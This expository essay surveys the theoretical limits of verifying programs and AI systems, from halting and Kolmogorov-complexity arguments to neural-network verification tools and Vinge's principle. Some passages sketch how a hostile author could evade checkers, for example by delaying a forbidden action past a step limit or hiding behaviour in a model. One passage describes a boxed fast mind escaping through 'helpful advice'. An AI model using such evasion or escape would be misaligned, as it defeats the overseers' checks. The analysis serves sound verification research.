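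The Riemann Hypothesis took more than a century and a half to prove, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through the full exported proof in about 28 minutes. A recipient who could never have found the proof can still use it, provided that somebody also shows that the 744-state machine correctly searches for a counterexample.

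Some individual machines run forever, but a particular proof system can never prove that they do. Mathematicians usually base their proofs on a system called ZF, or a slightly stronger version of it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches through all proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that ZF cannot prove this. A checker that accepts only ZF proofs will therefore never confirm that the machine runs forever. As with DEFY, a stronger system that assumes ZF's consistency can prove it easily.

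### Does complexity prevent certification?

These cases suggest that the length of a program says little about how hard it is to verify. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that a different measure does set a limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x },

where U is a fixed machine that runs programs and |q| is the length of program q in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million random coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself will produce it.

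Hasan considers single interactions with an AI system. Each text x records an input z, the system's output y and a policy Π. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy on that input. The theorem says that, for any proof system T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list, there is some size beyond which no n has a provable statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

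To see why, suppose that T did prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then go through all proofs in T until it found one for a given n, and print the x mentioned there. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to specify n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. It would print a text that supposedly no program of n bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so T proves no such statement once n is large enough. ∎

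The argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on compliance. We could replace P(x) with "1 = 1" and the proof would still work. It shows only that T cannot prove that x is complex, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974.

Hasan uses this theorem to derive a corollary about compliance alone, which states that no fixed proof system can certify all compliant interactions whose complexity exceeds a given bound. The corollary does not follow, because certifying that an interaction complies does not require proving that it is complex.

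A simple policy shows the problem. Suppose a vehicle receives a camera image and the policy requires it to output STOP. The image may consist of a million random pixels, which makes the whole record extremely complex. A checker can ignore the image, read the output and certify that it is STOP. It can do this for every compliant interaction, however complex, even though it can never prove that the image is complex.

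The example also meets Hasan's condition that a policy must have many compliant records. There must be a constant d such that, for infinitely many m, at least 2^(m−d) records of length m comply. If the output and the policy take up d bits, the remaining m − d bits can take any value, so exactly 2^(m−d) records comply.

The corollary fails in the same way for any policy that a program can test on a single interaction, such as a minimum stopping distance. If an interaction complies, a proof system that can follow the steps of a calculation can prove it by carrying out the test. The limits on proving that a program will comply on all inputs forever come from the halting problem and from constructions like DEFY.

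Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each interaction. If the corollary were true, this would not help, because T has no proof to attach to an interaction it cannot certify.

### Random programs and hostile authors

The hard machines described so far were either found by exhaustive search or built to encode a difficult problem. To measure how common such difficulties are among programs in general, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe.

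A test then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if BAD had not occurred. With a limit of 8 steps, the test caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, the miss rate fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. With 64 steps, the test missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and with 128 or more it missed none. Unsafe programs typically performed BAD within six steps.

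Confidentiality was harder to test. Between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, failed the test however long it ran. With a limit of 4,096 steps, all 5,434 of these programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. One sequence was longer whenever the test stopped, so the program appeared to leak information. For some rules, then, the obstacle occasionally affects even random programs.

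For the rule against BAD, Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". These rates apply to randomly drawn instructions and would be different for programs that people or AI systems write. They are a particularly poor guide when the author wants to deceive the checker, because such an author can defeat a 128-step test by making the program count to 1,000 before it performs BAD.

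An author who knows how the checker works can fool it even more reliably. In a separate simulation, Pérez-Acle wrote a program against each of eight checkers, and each checker had to predict whether its program would perform BAD within a time limit. Seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran the program for half the allowed time and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation. The eighth, which ran the program for the entire time allowed, was always right.

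A capable author might also know mathematics that the checker does not. Suppose an author secretly finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The author could write a version of the Goldbach program that starts its search just below that number. Most mathematicians would expect the program to run forever, and a checker that relied on their opinion would approve it, but the program would perform BAD within moments of starting.

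Disclosed code from a capable and possibly hostile author therefore belongs with the adversarial cases. The recipient can infer little about how a checker will perform on such code from its good record on ordinary programs. But the author's advantage depends on the checker making mistakes. If the checker is sound, even the most capable author cannot get an unsafe program approved, because the checker approves only programs it can prove safe. It would reject both the program that counts to 1,000 and the altered Goldbach program.

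The author must then submit something the checker can verify. An honest author of ordinary software can often do this by writing simpler code or supplying a proof. An honest developer of a neural network has less control, because training adjusts the weights to improve performance, not to make proofs about the model easier. Honest developers may therefore fail the check too, so a failure is only weak evidence that the author is hostile.

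## Do memory limits and deadlines make checking possible?

The proofs of undecidability rely on programs having unlimited time and memory, which real computers don't provide. A machine with no outside input and m bits of memory, including the record of which instruction comes next, has at most 2^m states, so a checker can determine how any such machine will behave by running it for 2^m steps.

A simple counter shows what this is worth. It starts with all m bits at 0, adds 1 at each step and performs BAD when every bit is 1. A checker that runs it at a billion steps per second needs the following times:

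| Memory | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits. But anyone who reads the counter's code can see at once that it will perform BAD, so the table shows only how much work one crude method requires, and a cleverer method might require less.

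### The budget theorem

Suppose we limit every program to T steps and ask only whether it performs BAD within them. A checker can find out by running the program, but Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct method can be much faster than this on every program.

Let D be a checker that always answers this question correctly. We can write a program that contains a copy of D and, like DEFY, can obtain its own text:

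```
RACE:
    run D to find out whether RACE performs BAD within T steps
    if D answers no: perform BAD
    if D answers yes: stop
```

Suppose D answers a few steps before the limit. If it answers no, RACE performs BAD before the limit, and if it answers yes, RACE stops without performing BAD, so D is wrong in both cases. D can be right only if it takes so long that RACE reaches the limit while still waiting for the answer. RACE has then not performed BAD within T steps, and D can correctly answer no.

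The exact bound allows for the overhead of running one program inside another. Let t be the number of steps D takes on this question and ℓ the length of the question in bits. On computers that can simulate a program with at most a constant-factor slowdown,

c(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where c and c₀ do not depend on T. Since ℓ grows only with the number of digits in T, D needs roughly T/c steps when T is large. RACE itself stays short, because T is just a number written in its code. One more digit in T barely lengthens the program but makes the check about ten times as long.

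Pérez-Acle's simulation with eight checkers used programs like RACE, which is why only the checker that ran for the whole limit was always right.

A recipient could instead run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks BAD if the program attempts it. This also takes about T steps. The theorem implies that an always-correct check done before running the program can be at most a constant factor faster than the sandbox in the worst case. A check that is faster than that on every program must sometimes abstain or make a mistake.

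Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to finite machines by setting T = 2^m, and concludes that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps. However, the proof doesn't show that RACE fits into m bits, since RACE needs room for D's working memory as well as its own short code. The theorem therefore shows that checking what a program does within 2^m steps can take on the order of 2^m steps, but not that checking a program confined to m bits can take that long.

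Deciding whether a program with m bits of memory ever reaches a given instruction is known to be PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

### How much memory does a checker need?

A second corollary concerns memory. Suppose D is always right about programs that use at most m bits, and uses s bits itself. A version of RACE without the deadline runs D on its own code and then does the opposite of what D predicted. It needs s + k bits, where k depends on the size of D's code. If s + k were at most m, this program would be one of those D must judge, and D would be wrong about it. So

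s > m − k.

A checker therefore needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. Running a program for 2^m steps takes m bits for a copy of the program's memory, about m more for a step counter, and some overhead. Time is a much greater obstacle to this method than memory.

Both results concern checkers that never abstain and receive no help. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be small and fast, like the one that searches a program's text for BAD. Certificates and exchanges with a stronger program can let a small checker judge much larger programs. Both results also concern the worst case, so they give no information about the average program.

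### AI systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose using these limits as a design principle. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they argue that developers should build AI systems that are certain to halt. They published an expanded version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, in 2025.

They assume that a judge function J has already been written, where J(i, o) is 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 otherwise. An AI system is aligned, in their sense, if J accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned in this sense. But an ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops after a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so if its input has L bits, a checker can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply J to every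 output.

A small network that reads five 32-bit sensor values has 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A computer that tested 10^18 of them every second would need more than 10^22 years to test them all.

Melo and colleagues also suggest that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. As the COUNT example showed, this is true only if the inputs have a limited length. Their test of a neural network works because the network has finitely many possible inputs and is guaranteed to halt.

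Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method, a filter that runs J on each output before the system releases it. If J rejects the output, the system releases a harmless substitute that J accepts. J therefore accepts every released output, however the network behaves. Running J takes time, and the system loses some usefulness whenever it releases a substitute. The filter works well when J is simple, for example when it requires a probability to lie between 0 and 1. For a requirement like "do no harm", most of the difficulty is in writing J, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

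Putting the model in a loop can break both guarantees. A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and developers set a maximum length in case it never does. An agent such as Codex adds an outer loop, which can run forever even if every call to the model halts. J has also approved each output only on its own, and outputs that are acceptable alone can be harmful together. One command might copy a private file into a shared folder, and a later one might publish the folder.

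Melo and colleagues propose a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls over time until nothing the agent could achieve would make continuing worthwhile. Only the counter guarantees halting. The falling reward gives the agent a reason to stop if it maximises that reward, which a checker would first have to establish.

A counter makes the agent's behaviour decidable if each tool result also has a maximum length, but it does not make the check practical. An agent that receives 100 tool results of 1,000 characters each, at 8 bits per character, takes in 800,000 bits and could face 2^800,000 sequences of results. Melo and colleagues recommend keeping such numbers near 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. A supercomputer that performed 10^18 tests per second could test 2^80 inputs in two weeks. But 80 bits is only ten characters of text, so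 an agent that could be tested this way could read almost nothing.

### Must a designer certify every finite machine?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the undecidability elsewhere. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list exactly the statements of first-order logic that are true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them, and first-order logic can express claims about "every object" or "some object".

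The proof again starts from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a statement that describes a complete run of M that ends in a halt. The objects are the steps and the tape cells, and the relations specify what each cell contains at each step and where the machine is. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M halts. The statement's negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts, and no procedure can confirm this for every such M.

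Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no general method can certify safety across all of them, but concedes that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed structure. A recipient who will run an agent on one particular computer needs an answer only for that computer.

Gumbau Mezquita demands more because a self-modifying agent may turn into something the check did not cover. But on a computer with fixed memory, rewriting the code only changes the contents of that memory. Every rewritten version is therefore among the 2^m states, and an exhaustive check covers it. If the agent could acquire more hardware, an upper bound on its total memory would still leave a single finite check. The check would have to cover all finite machines only if no such bound exists.

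Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement, so a proof about a particular design may still be possible. For example, a calculator with no instruction for BAD is safe however much memory it has. Gumbau Mezquita's separate theorem about whether safety survives self-modification does not depend on Trakhtenbrot's.

The objection about computing time is stronger. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, so no checker can be sound, complete and fast on every case. This assumes that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time solution. That assumption does not support the further claim that every method must take exponential time, because there are growth rates between polynomial and exponential. But it is enough to show that finiteness does not guarantee easy checking, which Melo and colleagues also accept.

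### Why simple neural networks are hard to check

Testing every input ignores the structure of a neural network, and a checker can exploit that structure. In a ReLU network, each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with 0. We write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three such neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

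max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

Bollig proves that a large class of questions about ReLU networks is decidable, even though their inputs may be any real numbers. Each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A network with k neurons has at most 2^k combinations of on and off. Within each combination the network is linear, so linear programming, a standard method, can quickly determine whether an allowed input leads to a forbidden output.

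Checking is hard because there are so many combinations of on and off. The question "can an allowed input produce a forbidden output?" is NP-complete. It is in NP because, whenever the answer is yes, the right combination is a certificate that a checker can test in polynomial time. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

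We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two kinds of neuron do the work:

- ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 if it is true.
- x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive if x lies in between.

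The network adds up the first kind of result over all clauses and the second over all variables. Both totals can be 0 at once exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast checker for this network could therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-complete.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It stays hard even if the weights and constants can only be zero, one negative value or one positive value. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons, and it is unlikely that any practically useful class of networks is always easy to check. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who builds some kinds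 of model can hide behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

### What current tools can verify

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and good tools avoid trying most of the combinations. They first compute bounds on the output for all allowed inputs at once. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the property holds. If not, the tools split the problem, for instance by halving the range of an input or treating a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, and compute tighter bounds for each part.

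Suppose a network computes x − x for x between 0 and 1. A crude method that bounds the two terms separately shows only that the result lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x in half and applying the method to each half narrows the bounds to −0.5 and 0.5. More splitting brings them closer to the true answer, 0.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well such tools now work. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with the AI tool Claude Code over two months, came second with 3,108.

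The competition's networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs the property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers describing the aircraft |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to the pixel values of one image |

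The collision-avoidance networks each have 300 neurons, which can be on or off in up to 2^300 combinations. Early verification attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allowed just under two minutes per problem.

The 94% success rate applies to the competition's problems, not to neural networks in general. The competing teams vote on which sets of problems enter the main track, and almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. VGG-16, the largest network, accounts for 18 problems. Most of the properties checked are also narrow. For example, a proof that small changes to one photograph do not alter its label gives no guarantee about other photographs.

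The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems includes networks that were rewritten to compute the same function but are harder to verify, because more of their neurons can switch between on and off. An author could use the same method to deliberately make a network harder to check.

Honest authors can do the opposite and train a network to be easier to verify, though verification can still fail. In a separate test on six image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The failure rate for one classifier was 14%. Training for greater robustness also lowers accuracy. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 57.2% for a network of the same design trained to withstand changes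 of 8/255.

The tools themselves can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Networks with a fixed number of inputs are easier to check than recurrent networks, which read sequences of any length and feed their state back into themselves at each step. In an idealised recurrent network, the numbers have unlimited precision, so they can store unlimited information, much like a Turing machine's tape. According to Bollig's notes, no procedure can decide whether such a network accepts at least one sequence.

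Transformers, the networks behind current language models, show a similar pattern. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) contrasts the NP-complete problem for a fixed number of inputs with an undecidable one for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that, in the usual mathematical model, it is undecidable whether some input makes a transformer accept. If the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does, the question becomes decidable but remains very hard.

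Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) show in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size, because a small transformer can describe a very complicated set of texts. A finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, may need doubly exponentially many states to describe the same set.

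This also limits the strategy of translating a language model into an automaton, which is easier to analyse. The method in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) needs a table with about |Σ|^(2θ) entries, where |Σ| is the number of distinct text pieces the model uses and θ limits the length of the texts considered. With 50,000 pieces and θ = 5, the table would have about 10^47 entries.

These hardness results allow texts of any length, but a deployed model accepts only a limited amount of text at a time. This limit makes questions about a single output decidable, and running the model on a prompt is an easy way to check whether it produces a forbidden output. Showing that no such prompt exists is hard, and current tools are far from doing it for a large language model. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to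 make verification feasible.

The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to language. They sort sentences into two classes, for example by recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A tool then tries to prove that the small classifier gives the right answer throughout a region around rephrased versions of the sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any rephrasing whose numbers fall outside the region.

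## What can be known about a program smarter than its checker?

Vinge's principle concerns an obstacle that TRAP and the Goldbach program don't raise, a gap in ability between the program and its checker.

### From a rejected story to a principle

Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot write out the plans of a character smarter than the author.

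Vinge (1993) extended the difficulty from fictional characters to the future in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers who carefully extrapolated technology felt "an opaque wall across the future", because superhuman minds would soon shape events. He called their arrival a point where "our models must be discarded".

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky narrowed the idea on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *Vinge's Principle* covers only the prediction of exact moves, and only in domains too complicated for perfect play. It argues from the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, therefore cannot predict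 all its moves.

The argument applies only to complicated domains. Any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play it better, however intelligent. The argument also rules out only complete prediction, so some moves may still be predictable. A beginner can foresee Deep Blue's move when only one is legal, without being a strong player.

### What access to the code changes

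A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper to predict every move. This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument, because that person would be running Deep Blue by hand and would therefore play as well as it does. Arbital allows for this case by saying that the prediction must be made "without machine aid".

A recipient who has an agent's code can run a copy to find its exact output for any input they can supply and any fixed sequence of random draws.

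The recipient still has no shortcut for predicting what the program will do. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so a person who examined one per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A computer could do this far sooner, but by Pérez-Acle's budget theorem, no method that is always right can be much faster than running the program in the worst case. The recipient may therefore get the prediction no earlier than the action. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times as fast as its keepers, who would need nearly two years to replay one minute of its thought.

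The recipient also needs the input the program will receive. Deep Blue's tenth move depends on Kasparov's first nine, which aren't in Deep Blue's code. An agent that reads email and web pages will meet situations that nobody thought to test.

Even so, the recipient can learn more than someone who can only watch the program. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two models of the world that an AI might be using. Both fit everything an observer has seen, but they lead to opposite decisions once somebody intervenes to change one variable, so the observer cannot tell which decision to expect. A recipient with the code can change the variable, run the program and see which decision it makes.

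### What stays knowable about a chess engine

A typical chess engine looks at each of its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line, giving higher scores to positions that are better for the engine. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the engine, and plays the move with the highest guaranteed score.

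A reader can see from this description that the engine picks the move with the highest score, and so that it plays to win, though nobody can tell from it what the next move will be. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection* (2016), writes that Deep Blue's programmers reached a "well-justified but abstract belief" about their program in this way. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict, and most formal work on it concerns agents that build their own successors.

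Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how much this belief adds. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities, so your forecast of the next move is the same for both players. Yet you expect RandomBlue to be much easier to beat. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect the move is better than you realized, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing how a player chooses its moves therefore helps you predict the result, even when it doesn't change your forecast of the next move.

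The expectation that a strong engine will win is an inference that depends on the conditions. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, considers AlphaZero, a chess program rated around 3,500 on the Elo scale of playing strength. The essay takes a pawn to be worth about 200 points and estimates that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it reliably. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that losing a queen lowers a player's rating ten times as much as losing a pawn. If the estimate is right, someone who knew only that AlphaZero is superhuman and plays to win would wrongly predict that it would beat the grandmaster.

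That an engine outputs only legal moves can be proved outright, if its designer builds it like this:

```
PLAY(position):
    move = SEARCH(position)
    if move is in LEGAL(position): output move
    otherwise: output the first move in LEGAL(position)
```

Both output lines send a member of LEGAL(position), so PLAY never outputs anything else while the game is in progress. The proof doesn't depend on how SEARCH works, so SEARCH could be Deep Blue, a neural network or a program by a hostile author, as long as it can only return a value and cannot write to the output or tamper with LEGAL. PLAY is the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed, with a legality test as the judge.

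LEGAL must also match the laws of chess. This is much easier than playing well, and in python-chess, a programming library, testing a proposed move takes one line. Programmers commonly test their move generators by listing all moves from a position to a fixed depth and comparing the result with an existing engine's, as *Chess Engine Move Generations* (2026) describes. This comparison could miss an error, but a proof is possible here too. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd wrote the laws of chess into a theorem prover and built databases of all endgames with four pieces and no pawns that provably follow from those laws.

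Hurd's databases record how many moves it takes to force checkmate from each winning position, so a program that follows them plays perfectly. The claim that the program will win from a given position is a theorem in these endgames, but still a well-supported guess when all 32 pieces are on the board.

### When harm depends on strategy

The rule "never perform BAD" resembles legality. It names an operation, and a checker can look for that operation without following the program's reasoning or making a forecast. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Michael Nielsen's reply to Vinge that even if predictions about a world with dominant AI become much less reliable, "we can work on excluding some possibilities". A safety specification excludes possibilities in this sense.

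Other rules are too hard for a weak checker to enforce. Suppose the engine must never put its opponent in a losing position. A position can be lost thirty moves before checkmate, and often only a strong player can tell. A filter could block checkmate itself, because the python-chess library has a one-line test for it. This would stop the last move of Scholar's mate, a trap shown in the library's introduction that wins the game for White in four legal moves. But the filter would still let the engine capture almost everything its opponent has.

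A strategy can cause harm through a series of actions that are each permitted, and recognising the harm in time may take about as much skill as planning it. Vinge imagines a fast-thinking mind locked up with only limited access to the outside. Over years of its own time, it could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. A proof that this mind outputs only text would not rule out the escape.

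Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes the same boundary from the weaker agent's side. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An agent that talks to people has no such boundary, and nobody can write LEGAL for a domain like human psychology. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts human psychology among the domains whose rules we may not fully know. In such a domain we might fail to recognise a solution even if we saw it in advance, like somebody in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner.

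A designer could restrict the agent to outputs too simple to contain a strategy, such as a single yes or no on a question that people can check afterwards. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

The alternative is to rely on knowing what the agent is trying to do, as in "it plays to win". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) considers it a problem that uncertainty about a system's actions grows with its capability, even if we understand its goals. This uncertainty is harmless in Deep Blue because people can read the goal in its code. In a language model, whatever corresponds to a goal is spread across the weights, so people can't check it by reading them. A mistake about the goal also matters more when the agent is more capable, because the agent is more likely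 to achieve its actual goal.

### How complex must a predictor be?

The Deep Blue argument depends on the vague word "smarter". In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved a related result that uses program length instead. He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor p is a program that reads the first n symbols and always stops with a guess at the next. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It can use unlimited time and data. Complexity again means Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program for the sequence or predictor.

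For any predictor p, we can define a sequence that p gets wrong at every step:

x_(n+1) = 1 − p(x_1 … x_n).

A program that generates this sequence consists of p and a little extra code, so the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. The sequence it always gets wrong must then have complexity above n, which gives

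K(p) > n − c. ∎

A predictor that correctly predicts all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

Legg's predictor sees only past outputs, so the result does not prove that a simple checker with access to a complex agent's program cannot foresee what the agent will do. If the predictor were also given the program that generates each sequence, a short interpreter could predict every sequence perfectly by running the program.

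Complexity is also a poor measure of how hard a particular sequence is to predict. A million random digits followed by zeros forever is a very complex sequence, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program reaches in fewer than 2^n steps. After n symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the sequence so far. Any agent that people could actually run is fast enough for this result to apply. But for n = 100 the predictor needs more than 10^60 steps, so time is again the obstacle for real programs.

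Legg also proved that for any reliable proof system there is some m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable systems. The argument is the same as for Hasan's theorem, and uses a short program that searches for such a proof and prints the predictor it mentions. Unlike Hasan's corollary about compliance, this result follows, because a predictor this powerful has to be too complex for a short program to print.

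So nobody can certify that a program has this much predictive power. A checker might still prove that the same program outputs only 0 or 1, much as it can prove that a chess engine makes only legal moves.

### Unpredictable and unverifiable are different claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for both. His 2019 paper defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even if we know its goals. His proof is that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This is the same argument as the one about Deep Blue, and it has the same exception for somebody who runs a copy of the program.

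Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict outcomes, and can predict actions better than chance, but he concludes that unpredictability means completely safe AI will never be possible. This doesn't follow if "safe" means meeting a specification like the one for PLAY. The conclusion is more plausible for harms that depend on strategy, but he would still have to show that nobody can verify their absence, which doesn't follow from unpredictability alone.

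In a separate argument for unverifiability, Yampolskiy (2016) points out in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that a proof is only as trustworthy as its checker. The checker may contain errors, so something else must check it, and so on without end. Our confidence in the proof can therefore grow but never reach 100%.

This regress does not depend on how intelligent the program is. It applies equally to a proof about a pocket calculator, and Yampolskiy applies it to mathematics and ordinary software. The result is also a matter of degree, since repeated checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If verification required absolute certainty, no mathematical theorem could be verified.

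Writers often treat the two claims as one. Yampolskiy quotes the verification researcher Gerwin Klein, who said that a system with "truly unexpected behaviour" cannot be verified as safe "because you just don't know what it will do". Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, repeats the remark and says complete control requires that we can fully predict an AI's actions and that the AI obeys safety requirements in all scenarios. Under that definition, an AI that meets every requirement is still not under complete control if we can't fully predict its actions.

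PLAY is a counterexample to Klein's remark because its moves are provably legal even though they can surprise everyone. The Goldbach program is the reverse case, since every step is predictable but the program is still unverified.

### Would a cleverer checker help?

One remedy for a gap in ability is a more capable checker, perhaps another AI. It would find more proofs, but it would also need checking. Towers of AI supervisors have the same problem. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) avoid this problem by assuming that everyone already trusts the AI and is right to. They show that the AI must still fail on a program that the people who trust it can easily check.

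They define three terms strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The task is to say whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Let A be an AI system that does this, and suppose for now that A always gives an answer and uses no randomness. The "Gödel program" asks A about itself:

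```
GÖDEL:
    if A(GÖDEL) = "well-behaved": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

If A answered "well-behaved", GÖDEL would loop forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore doesn't give this answer, so GÖDEL stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps to prove that GÖDEL is well-behaved. A can't give this answer itself, however intelligent it is, because doing so would make the answer false. It has to answer "don't know", so it isn't a human-level reasoner in the strict sense.

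We already know from DEFY that every sound checker misses at least one safe program. Panigrahy and Sharan add that unless people trust A to be accurate, they have no proof that GÖDEL stops either.

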